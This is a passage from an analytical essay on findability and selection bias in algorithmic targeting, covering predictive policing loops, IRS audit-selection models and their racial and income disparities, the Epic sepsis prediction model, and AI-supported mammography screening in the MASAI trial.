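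Other studies are more favorable to AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel and more cited, but that the results depended heavily on how researchers used it. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none, much like the public "floodlights" that Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend. Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug development so far.

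*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) analyzed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. It found that after ChatGPT's release, the range of ideas contracted and papers made far fewer null claims, such as a claim that a treatment has no effect. The timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused these changes. But fewer null claims could make later searches worse, because researchers can learn from a published null result that someone has already looked there.

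In the same study, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. They preferred ideas that resembled their own work, and valued an idea's chance of being right over its novelty. A model trained on such ratings could learn the same preferences and steer researchers back toward familiar topics. Among the models that generated the ideas, reasoning models explored more widely than those without reasoning training, which produced a narrow set of similar ideas.

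### When the loop dies out

The loop depends on having records only from places where someone chose to look. Weather forecasters avoid this problem because their forecasts don't affect whether it rains. Similarly, residents' crime reports can give police information about districts that officers rarely visit.

In the urn model, residents' reports stop the runaway feedback but don't remove the error. Suppose North and South again have crime rates of 20% and 30%, residents report crimes in the same proportion, and the system gives equal weight to reports and officers' finds. North's share of patrols then settles at about 35%, which is much better than zero but still below the correct 40%. North gets 40% only if the system ignores the officers' finds or corrects them for the number of patrols.

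Crime reports can also be biased. Lum and Isaac point out that people's willingness to report crimes depends partly on how much they trust the police. Some offenses, such as private drug use, may have no victim to report them.

Random checks are another remedy, and some tax agencies use them. Suppose the police reserve ten patrols in each round, send five to each district whatever the records show, and estimate crime rates from these patrols alone. After 100 rounds, or 500 visits to each district, the estimates would typically be off by about two percentage points, accurate enough to detect a difference of ten.

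Random checks can also find kinds of cases nobody was looking for. In the tax office with 800 unopened returns, 20 random checks would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of the 45 subsidiary frauds. The inspector would still have to recognize the fraud, and one trained only on missing receipts might record the return as honest.

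## Tax audits and fraud: likely hits or large losses

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also audits some taxpayers at random. Its National Research Program samples some groups more heavily than others and examines the selected returns almost line by line. Black used about 71,900 of these audits, from 2010 to 2014, to compare ways of choosing whom to audit. Random selection avoids the problem of selective labels. Even these audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes, so the study probably understates the value of auditing the hardest cases.

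The IRS's ordinary audit rates in those years didn't track how much tax people understated. Among people earning up to $1 million in 2014, those with the lowest incomes had a higher audit rate than anyone except those near the top of that range. The random audits show that people with higher incomes are more likely to understate their tax, and that the average amount understated is largest in the top tenth of incomes.

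The study's main simulation limits audits to 0.644% of taxpayers, or about 1.125 million a year, which was the IRS's average for the period. The researchers trained each model on three-quarters of the random audits and used it to score the rest. The simulated agency audits the returns with the highest scores until it reaches the limit. The researchers then scaled the results up to the whole country. An audit counts as finding nothing if the taxpayer understated their tax by less than $200.

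### Predicting cases and predicting dollars

A *classifier* estimates the probability that a return understates tax by at least $200, and a *regression* model estimates the dollar amount. The study trained a *random forest* of each kind, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It also tested a simpler linear classifier that adds up weighted features of the return. The linear classifier resembles the IRS's historical method, although the agency keeps its actual models confidential.

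| Selector | Audits that find nothing | Tax detected per year | Tax detected per audit | Overlap with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-forest classifier | 3.5% | $3.05 billion | $2,700 | 0% |
| Linear classifier | 12.8% | $6.07 billion | $5,400 | 9% |
| Random-forest regression | 23.3% | $10.22 billion | $9,100 | 23% |
| Oracle | 0% | $29.40 billion | $26,100 | 100% |

The random-forest classifier is much better than the linear one at predicting who has understated their tax, but it detects only half as much money. A classifier treats a $300 mistake and a $30,000 mistake the same, so it ranks returns only by how likely they are to contain a mistake. With an audit budget of 0.644%, the returns the random forest selected came almost entirely from people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and none came from the top fifth.

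Misreporting is more common in that top fifth, but Black suggests that it is also harder to predict. A group can have a high rate of misreporting but few members whose misreporting a model can predict with near certainty. The linear classifier was probably too crude to pick out the near-certain cases at lower incomes. Its audit rate rose roughly with income, so it caught more of the large cases. Two other classifiers fit the pattern. Audits selected by a flexible one found nothing in 4.2% of cases and detected $4.05 billion, while those selected by a simple one found nothing in 15.3% and detected $5.42 billion.

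Switching the random forest from classification to regression more than tripled the tax detected. The regression model led to about 223,000 fewer confirmed cases than the classifier, but its cases were much larger. Examiners' time cost about $500 million instead of $80 million, and the extra $420 million brought in another $7.2 billion, or about $17 per extra dollar spent.

The regression model also audits more people who owe nothing substantial, about 262,000 a year compared with 39,000 for the classifier. An audit can take a lot of time and cause stress, and it can delay a refund that a family needs for rent. An agency might reasonably give up some revenue to spare these people, but choosing the classifier would mean giving up about $32,000 of detected tax for each fruitless audit avoided.

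A classifier can take some account of amounts if the dollar threshold for a misreport is higher, though it still ignores how far each case exceeds that threshold. When the study raised the threshold from $200 to $10,000, the random-forest classifier selected high-income people almost exclusively and detected about $10.1 billion, nearly as much as regression. But 64.1% of its audits then counted as finding nothing, apparently in part because an audit that found $9,000 no longer counted as a success. A $5,000 threshold also raised the amount detected, to $6.48 billion, but concentrated the audits even more heavily on lower incomes.

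Even the regression model detected only about a third as much as the oracle. Much of that gap comes from facts that nobody can learn from a tax return before an audit, and a better objective can't remove that part.

### Fairness constraints on the wrong list

The study also tested whether standard algorithmic fairness methods would shift audits away from people with low incomes. It divided taxpayers into ten income groups and trained the random-forest classifier under different constraints. In a separate test, it applied a rule directly to the audit list, requiring that the audit rate never fall as income rises.

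| Constraint | Audits that find nothing | Tax detected per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | $3.05 billion |
| Same audit rate in every income group | 8.0% | $2.75 billion |
| Same audit rate in every group for people who misreport | 12.4% | $0.69 billion |
| As above, and the same rate in every group for people who don't | 13.6% | $0.53 billion |
| Audit rate never falls as income rises | 4.0% | $3.00 billion |

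The three constraints applied in training reduced the tax detected and increased the number of fruitless audits. They also didn't make the final selection for audit equal across income groups, because the training method equalizes a model's yes-or-no predictions over all returns, while the agency audits only the highest-ranked ones. With the first constraint, for example, the model flagged 35% to 37% of the training returns in every income group, as intended. But the budget covers fewer than one in fifty of the flagged returns, and the constraint doesn't control which ones.

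Adjusting the predictions after training didn't solve the problem. Two of the three constraints left the audit list unchanged, because the method mostly alters borderline predictions and the list contains only confident ones.

Applying the rule directly to the list cost just $50 million, but the model met it by auditing every income group from the fourth upward at the same rate, which kept as many audits as possible in the fourth. None of these constraints rewarded the model for choosing a large case over a small one. The regression model had no fairness constraint, yet its audit rates rose almost steadily with income and came close to the oracle's.

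### Card fraud by number and by amount

A bank that screens card payments also has to choose between detecting more frauds and detecting more of the stolen money. Suppose thieves make 900 fraudulent payments of $20 and 100 of $2,000. A system that catches all the small frauds but no large ones detects 90% of the frauds and 8% of the money, while one that catches all the large frauds but no small ones detects 10% of the frauds and 92% of the money.

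A bank usually has no fixed number of payments to stop, so it needs a cutoff instead of a shortlist. If a review costs $5 and always prevents the loss when the payment is fraudulent, the bank should review a payment whenever

probability of fraud × amount > $5

This means reviewing a $20 payment if the chance of fraud is above 25%, and a $2,000 payment if it is above 0.25%. A bank that used a 50% cutoff for every payment would review a $20 payment with a 60% chance of fraud, where the expected loss is $12, but let through a $2,000 payment with a 40% chance, where the expected loss is $800.

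Stopping a fraudulent payment can save more than the amount of that payment. If a thief tests a stolen card on a $20 purchase before trying a $2,000 one, stopping the first payment may prevent both losses. The formula should then use the total loss the bank expects to prevent.

### When some audits are much cheaper

The tax results so far assume the IRS can conduct a fixed number of audits. In practice, it checks most claims for low-income tax credits by letter and uses more in-person audits for people with higher incomes. Black estimated the cost of each kind of audit from examiners' recorded hours and pay, and found that auditing people in the top tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

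The study then replaced the fixed number of audits with a budget of $125 million, its estimate of what the IRS spent on examiners' time in an average year. The table compares ranking returns by each model's prediction alone with ranking them by that prediction divided by the audit's cost.

| Selector | Tax detected, prediction alone | Tax detected, prediction divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random-forest classifier | $3.7 billion | $19.0 billion |
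| Linear classifier | $2.3 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Random-forest regression | $2.2 billion | $21.1 billion |
| Oracle | $12.0 billion | $41.0 billion |

Without the division by cost, regression did worse than both classifiers because most of the budget went to a few expensive audits. Dividing by cost made it the best of the three, as expected from the general ranking rule. But with every model, the resulting list consisted almost entirely of lower-income people.

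This list isn't necessarily a case of findability bias, because an agency with little money should consider cost. But there are several objections to the figures behind it.

Part of the gain comes from auditing many more people. The oracle's total rises from $29.4 billion under the first budget to $41.0 billion under the second. Since $29.4 billion was the most that any 1.125 million audits could detect, the second list must contain more audits than that. The calculation includes the examiners' time but not the time and worry of the people they audit.

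Policy is also part of the reason these audits are cheap. The IRS chose to check low-income credits by letter, and it treats a failure to reply as an admission that the claim was wrong. Black cites a study of mail audits of one such credit, in which up to 75% of the people audited lost their claim because they didn't respond, the letter never reached them or their evidence was insufficient. Some of them were probably entitled to the money. The procedure therefore also makes it easy to record a claim as wrong, even when it was valid.

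The simulation probably also overstates how much cheap audits can detect. Its best list detects about $169 for every dollar spent, but the simulation takes its detected amounts from the research program's line-by-line audits and its costs from ordinary audits, many of which are letters about a single issue. A letter asking where a child lives, for example, won't uncover unreported business income.

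In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) use the IRS's internal accounts and enforcement logs and find much lower returns and the opposite ranking. An extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. The two studies measure costs and revenue differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, this result is a strong reason to doubt that auditing almost no high earners is the best use of the money.

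An audit can also change how people report their income afterward. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) finds that face-to-face audits generally increase later compliance strongly, while mail audits sometimes reduce it. An agency that counts only the tax found in the first audit will therefore tend to undervalue face-to-face audits, which are more expensive.

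Budget cuts can make hard cases even harder to audit. Between 2010 and 2019, the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who handle mail audits but 25% to 40% of those who conduct audits in person. The audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016.

### Which dollars to count

Someone who builds a model to predict dollars still has to choose which dollars matter. Elzayn and colleagues studied people who claim the earned income tax credit, which can be worth more than the tax they owe, in which case the government pays them the difference. The two main ways claimants can cheat or make mistakes are claiming a credit they don't qualify for, often because a child doesn't meet the rules, and underreporting their income. The IRS's main program for auditing these claimants looked for overclaimed credits.

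The researchers trained one random forest to predict the dollar amount of overclaimed credits and another to predict all underreported tax, including overclaimed credits. They then used each model to select 1.45% of claimants for audit, the actual audit rate in 2014. Since the IRS doesn't record race, they estimated it from names and neighborhoods and checked their method against voter records. The table uses their more conservative estimates of the racial gap.

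| How the audits are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Oracle for overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Oracle for total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

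Selecting returns for total underreporting instead of overclaimed credits reverses the racial gap and raises the average amount found by about 70%, because the returns selected contain different kinds of errors. The earned income credit was capped at $6,143 in 2014, but there is no limit to how much income someone can hide. The largest cases are people with substantial business income who report so little of it that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit. Among the returns chosen for total underreporting, 84% had underreported business income, compared with 31% of those chosen for overclaimed credits.

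People in this group are disproportionately non-Black, but about 27% of Black claimants' returns contain mistakes about children, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest this is partly because fewer Black Americans are married and the rules often prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child.

The choice between classification and regression, which mattered so much in Black's study, did not explain the racial gap here. Predicting the dollar amount of overclaimed credits still left the business owners near the bottom of the list, because most of what they owed did not come from those credits.

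Missing data may also contribute to the gap in audit rates. The actual gap is 1.96 percentage points, larger than the 1.08 points that a perfect predictor of overclaimed credits would produce. The IRS uses birth certificates to help check whether a child qualifies, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are much more likely to lack information about the father. A correct claim can then look suspicious because a record is incomplete.

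The better target costs more to audit. On average, the IRS spent $369.70 to audit a claimant with substantial business income and $23.09 to audit any other claimant. Switching targets would raise the more expensive group's share of audits from 3% to 93%, so the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33. The IRS would spend an extra $312 per audit to detect an extra $4,212.

An agency with no extra money would face a harder choice, because auditing one claimant with substantial business income costs as much as auditing about 16 without it. Elzayn and colleagues expect that the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants in the short term. They report that the overall pattern of detection and racial disparity changed little when they accounted for costs, even using the longer hours that examiners spend on research audits. The IRS might reduce the cost by requesting evidence of business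 deductions by mail, an option it planned to study.

### Changes at the IRS since 2023

Elzayn and colleagues first published their findings in January 2023. Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency was deeply concerned and would investigate the cause. That September the IRS (2023) promised that in fiscal year 2024 it would conduct substantially fewer mail audits focused on certain refundable credits.

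The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, TIGTA (2025), confirmed that the IRS had conducted fewer of these audits and changed how it selected earned income credit cases. But the IRS had not set measurable goals for reducing the racial disparity, so it is hard to judge whether the changes worked.

One change is that the IRS now selects the most productive cases as the pool changes during the tax season, according to a letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024). It had been taking a fixed number of cases from the pool, even though people who claim the credit early differ from those who file late. The new method could help if "productive" means the total tax detected. If it means the share of audits that confirm an error, the IRS could have the same problem as Black's random-forest classifier.

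The IRS also used new funding to audit more people with high incomes. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), an account of a later inspector general's report, shows that this increase partly reversed within a year. The agency started about 35,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal 2023, 58,000 in fiscal 2024 and 43,000 in fiscal 2025. Audits of people at or below that income fell by a smaller percentage between fiscal 2024 and 2025, from 329,000 to 264,000.

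Staff cuts were an important cause. Auditing and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, and the division for small businesses and self-employed people opened no audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended that September. The IRS also started far fewer audits of partnerships, which are complex cases. These fell from 6,709 in fiscal 2023 to 1,589 in fiscal 2025, though the decline began before the cuts and also reflected a reorganization and training delays. In fiscal 2025, the additional tax proposed after mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion, while the amount proposed after field audits was $5 billion lower than two years earlier.

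Audits may decline most steeply for people with the highest incomes. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* lists 6,786 audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more for fiscal 2025 and 2,264 for fiscal 2026, though the second figure appears to be a projection.

Total enforcement revenue is a poor measure of how much hidden tax the IRS finds, because most of it comes from debts the agency already knows about. In fiscal 2025, collecting these debts brought in $81.8 billion of the $93.8 billion total, while audits brought in only $6.5 billion. Yet the IRS estimates that underreporting makes up about 77% of the tax that people fail to pay voluntarily and on time, while tax that they report but don't pay makes up only 14%. Known debts are often the right place to start, since the IRS doesn't have to find them first. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's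 *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, Treasury officials reported a 12% rise in enforcement revenue for the first five months of fiscal 2026. That rise doesn't show that audits have recovered, because revenue from known debts can grow while the agency detects less hidden tax.

The IRS now hopes that AI will make up for some of the staff it has lost. It cut over a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and the workforce stayed mostly the same size in 2026 despite more than 4,000 new hires (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The agency already has hundreds of uses for AI and has not assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

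In November 2026 an IRS official said the agency was testing an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases (Contestability, *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”*, 2026). The agent would work on returns that other models had flagged, so it couldn't catch a large fraud those models had missed. It could still change which flagged cases are worth pursuing, depending on whether it saves more time on complex cases or on simple ones.

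## Medical triage and cancer screening

A hospital ward has more patients than its doctors can watch closely, and a cancer screening program examines thousands of healthy people for every few who are ill. Both now use software to decide where clinicians should look. A confirmed case may be worth little, as in tax audits where the sum is small, because a doctor has already spotted it or because the disease would never have harmed the patient.

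### Patients whom clinicians already suspect

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic Systems' medical-records software, gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 20 minutes. The score is based on the patient's record, including any antibiotics a doctor has ordered.

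Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the original version on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The researchers assumed that a clinician who orders antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a chemical that builds up in the blood of very ill patients) probably suspects sepsis already. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Tests of such models usually count an alert that comes after the order but before the formal onset as an early warning, although the clinician learns nothing from it.

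The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and two without it score 6 and 2. There are four ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without it, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

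For each hospitalization, Kamran and colleagues took the highest score before a given cutoff. The alert threshold was a score of 6.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | – | 5.9% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

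In the last row, the hit rate is about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so picking patients at random would have worked about as well.

Becker's Hospital Review gave different figures, reporting that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, and that this fell to 62% and then 53%. The same three numbers appear in a University of Michigan news release, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’*. They are the AUROCs from the first three rows written as percentages, not shares of patients. The model flagged 79% of sepsis cases over the whole stay and 38% before patients met the sepsis criteria. The 53% is higher than the paper's main result of 0.47 because it excludes only predictions made after a blood culture order, while the main result excludes those made after any of the four orders.

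Part of the fall occurs because less data is available early in a stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the sepsis criteria. To separate this effect from the model's dependence on clinicians' decisions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Thin data therefore probably account for much of the drop, and dependence on clinicians' decisions for much of the rest.

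That dependence started in training. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned from cases that clinicians had recognized and had little chance to learn from those they missed, which is another example of the selective labels problem. An alert adds little for a patient already on antibiotics, who is easy to identify, but could lead to treatment several hours earlier for a patient nobody has noticed.

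An Epic spokesperson told Becker's that other organizations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and found that patients had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use. These results don't contradict the Michigan study, because an alert might speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, perhaps by prompting a nurse or pharmacist to act. But the evidence on speed is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite another study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients didn't get antibiotics any sooner.

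In response to an earlier critical study, Epic had told TechTarget that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. This figure is more relevant because an alert should be valued only by the patients clinicians would otherwise miss, although Epic also has to weigh them against the false alarms.

### The later version and its effect on patients

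In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan's. The AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria was 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, it was still 0.80 to 0.90. The median correct warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the health system. The new version seems to have largely fixed the fault that Kamran and colleagues found.

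It still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients developed sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They didn't show clinicians the scores, so the scores couldn't influence who was tested or treated. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89. It didn't fall when the researchers excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order. Wong and colleagues found a drop of no more than 0.02 for lactate, so the two studies differ on how much the model still depends on that test.

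The headline figure also includes many easy comparisons. About 68% of the patients in the Boston study went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily tell someone with a sprained ankle from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75. These are the patients a busy doctor would most want help sorting.

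Wong and colleagues likewise suspect that the model is better at finding sepsis that begins before a patient arrives at the hospital than sepsis that develops there, which tends to be more complex. Their results also leave out two groups of patients. The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. The definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics, so patients who were never treated for sepsis didn't count as cases.

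Accuracy alone doesn't show whether patients do better. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared two groups of encounters in one health system, 86,884 from before clinicians could see the Epic model's scores and 14,254 from afterward. In the later period, 1.21% of patients died in the hospital, while a statistical model trained on the earlier period predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted (43.5% versus 47.0%), which is evidence against the worry that alerts lead to needless treatment.

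A one-third drop in deaths is too large to credit to the alerts alone. If sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in this system, as it does across US hospitals, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Something else probably changed, such as the mix of patients or other parts of their care. The later period ran only from late August to late December 2024, so it missed most of the winter. The result is encouraging, but a trial that randomly assigned wards or hospitals to use the alerts would be much more convincing.

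### Length bias and overdiagnosis

Cancer screening is more likely to catch slow-growing tumors than fast-growing ones, even when the person reading the scan makes no mistakes. This is known as *length bias*. A tumor usually becomes visible on a scan some time before it causes symptoms, and screening can catch it early only during that period, which is longer for slow-growing tumors.

Suppose that 100 slow tumors and 100 fast ones become detectable in a population every year. The slow ones remain detectable for four years before they cause symptoms, and the fast ones for six months. The number present on any given day is

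new tumors per year × years detectable

which comes to 100 × 4 = 400 slow tumors and 100 × 0.5 = 50 fast ones. A single screen that catches everything visible will therefore find eight slow tumors for every fast one, although the two kinds are equally common.

Repeated screening reduces the imbalance. If everyone comes back every two years, each later round finds the 200 slow tumors that have become detectable since the last one. Of the 200 new fast tumors, it finds only the 50 that appeared in the final six months. The other 150, which doctors call *interval cancers*, have already caused symptoms. The ratio of slow to fast tumors found is therefore four to one. Yearly screening would reduce it to two to one, but with twice as many appointments.

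Length bias can also make a useless screening program look successful. Suppose the slow tumors kill 10% of patients and the fast ones 60%, no matter when treatment starts, so screening saves nobody. Without screening, 35% of the patients die. Among patients whose tumors the first screen found, only about 16% die, because most of them have slow tumors.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms or death. Finding one of these is called *overdiagnosis*. Unlike a false positive, which further tests rule out, an overdiagnosed cancer is real, and a biopsy confirms it. If a screening program were judged by its hit rate, the case would count as a success, even though treatment can only harm the patient. In terms of the ranking rule, the finding has a high chance of confirmation and a negative value.

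Doctors can't tell which of their patients they have overdiagnosed, because they treat almost all of them. Researchers therefore compare screened and unscreened groups over many years. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, the unscreened group should eventually have as many, and any lasting excess in the screened group points to overdiagnosis. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites estimates from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. It also reports that organized mammography (X-ray screening of the breast) reduces deaths from breast cancer by roughly 20% to 30%, a substantial benefit to weigh against the harm of overdiagnosis.

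### Does AI add only easy cancers?

Software that finds more cancers could make this problem worse if the extra ones are mostly harmless. The best test so far is a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores.

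*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists detected 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. With AI, they did 44% fewer readings and had almost the same number of false positives (772, compared with 765). They called back only 39% of the women the software placed in its highest risk group, so they weren't simply following it. The trial therefore tested radiologists using AI, and its results wouldn't necessarily apply to AI working alone.

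The table shows some types of cancer. Higher grades are more aggressive, and in situ cancers have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. The table also lists triple-negative and lobular cancers among the invasive grades.

| Cancers found at screening | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive, grade I | 100 | 67 |
| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 |
| Invasive, grade III | 35 | 29 |
| Triple-negative (an aggressive type) | 16 | 6 |
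| Invasive lobular | 31 | 40 |
| In situ in the milk ducts, low grade | 3 | 3 |
| In situ in the milk ducts, intermediate grade | 29 | 20 |
| In situ in the milk ducts, high grade | 32 | 20 |

The additional cancers do tend to be ones that are easier to find. AI-supported screening found 53 more invasive cancers, and 33 of these were grade I, the only invasive grade with a statistically significant increase. But the number of low-grade in situ cancers, a leading candidate for overdiagnosis, didn't change, and the number of triple-negative cancers more than doubled. Chance could explain much of the triple-negative increase, because there were so few cases and so many cancer types to compare.

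Lobular cancer is the only type in the table that AI-supported screening found less often. Lobular cancers can be subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than the most common type to be diagnosed between screenings, so a real shortfall would be a clear example of findability bias. But the difference of nine is small enough to be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that didn't find lower AI scores for lobular cancers.

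A more direct test is to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless, interval cancers would have been just as common with AI as without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the two-year results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Lancet, January 2026).

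| Interval cancers | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Larger than 20 mm | 38 | 48 |
| More aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since 1.18 is just below 1.20, AI-supported screening narrowly passed. This result is valuable because the method saves radiologists almost half their reading.

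The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval ranges from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nonetheless presents a 12% reduction as an established finding. The trial also didn't show that the methods are equally good, because a difference smaller than the margin could still exist in either direction.

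The figures for aggressive subtypes are more suggestive. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), takes them as a sign that AI helps find cancers earlier and at a biologically more favorable point. He may be right, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively, and a split as uneven as 43 to 59 would arise by chance about one time in seven.

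*Sensitivity*, the share of all cancers that screening catches, improved significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. But overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity. The control group had 262 cancers found at screening and 93 interval cancers. Finding another 76 cancers at screening, all harmless, without preventing any interval cancers would raise sensitivity to 338/431, or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement could have happened without any benefit to patients.

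After two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The 65 additional cases must be a mix of tumors that would have surfaced later and tumors that never would have. If most would have surfaced later, the AI group should have fewer cancers, especially advanced ones, in later rounds of screening. The results so far make it unlikely that AI adds only easy-to-find cancers, but they don't show how many of the extra cancers matter. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, notes that no trial in the field yet has results on deaths.

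### Highest risk and greatest benefit

A model could find only dangerous cases that no doctor had noticed and still choose the wrong patients. Most triage models rank people by their risk of a bad outcome, whereas the value of treating someone is

risk without treatment − risk with treatment

Suppose a clinic can treat 100 people. In one group, 40% will have a heart attack without treatment and 38% with it. In another, the figures are 10% and 4%. A model that ranks people by risk will select the first group, even though treating 100 people from that group prevents two heart attacks and treating 100 from the second prevents six.

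Risk is much easier to estimate than benefit. Medical records show what happened to each patient, but not what would have happened under a different treatment. Researchers have to estimate benefit by comparing similar people who did and didn't get the treatment, preferably in a randomized trial.

*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes an attempt to do this with SPRINT, a large trial in which intensive blood-pressure control reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by 25% compared with standard care. Inoue and colleagues used a *causal forest*, which combines thousands of decision trees to estimate how much the treatment helps or harms people with a given set of characteristics. They found that treating everyone whose systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) was at least 130 lowered the risk by an average of 1.65 percentage points, while treating everyone the model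 predicted would benefit lowered it by 9.36 points.

The true advantage is probably smaller. A treatment that cuts risk by a quarter would lower it by 9.36 percentage points only in people whose risk started at about 37%, so the second figure depends on the model having found people who respond unusually well. Choosing patients by their estimated benefit also tends to select those whose benefit the model has overestimated. The comparison is most reliable when researchers estimate the benefit in one set of patients and check it in another.

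The people who gain most may also be hard to find in the data. Inoue describes a reanalysis of an experiment in Oregon that tested the effects of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. On average, coverage had no significant effect on blood pressure, but it did improve it in one subgroup, people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care. A model that estimated need from past medical bills would have ranked these people near the bottom.

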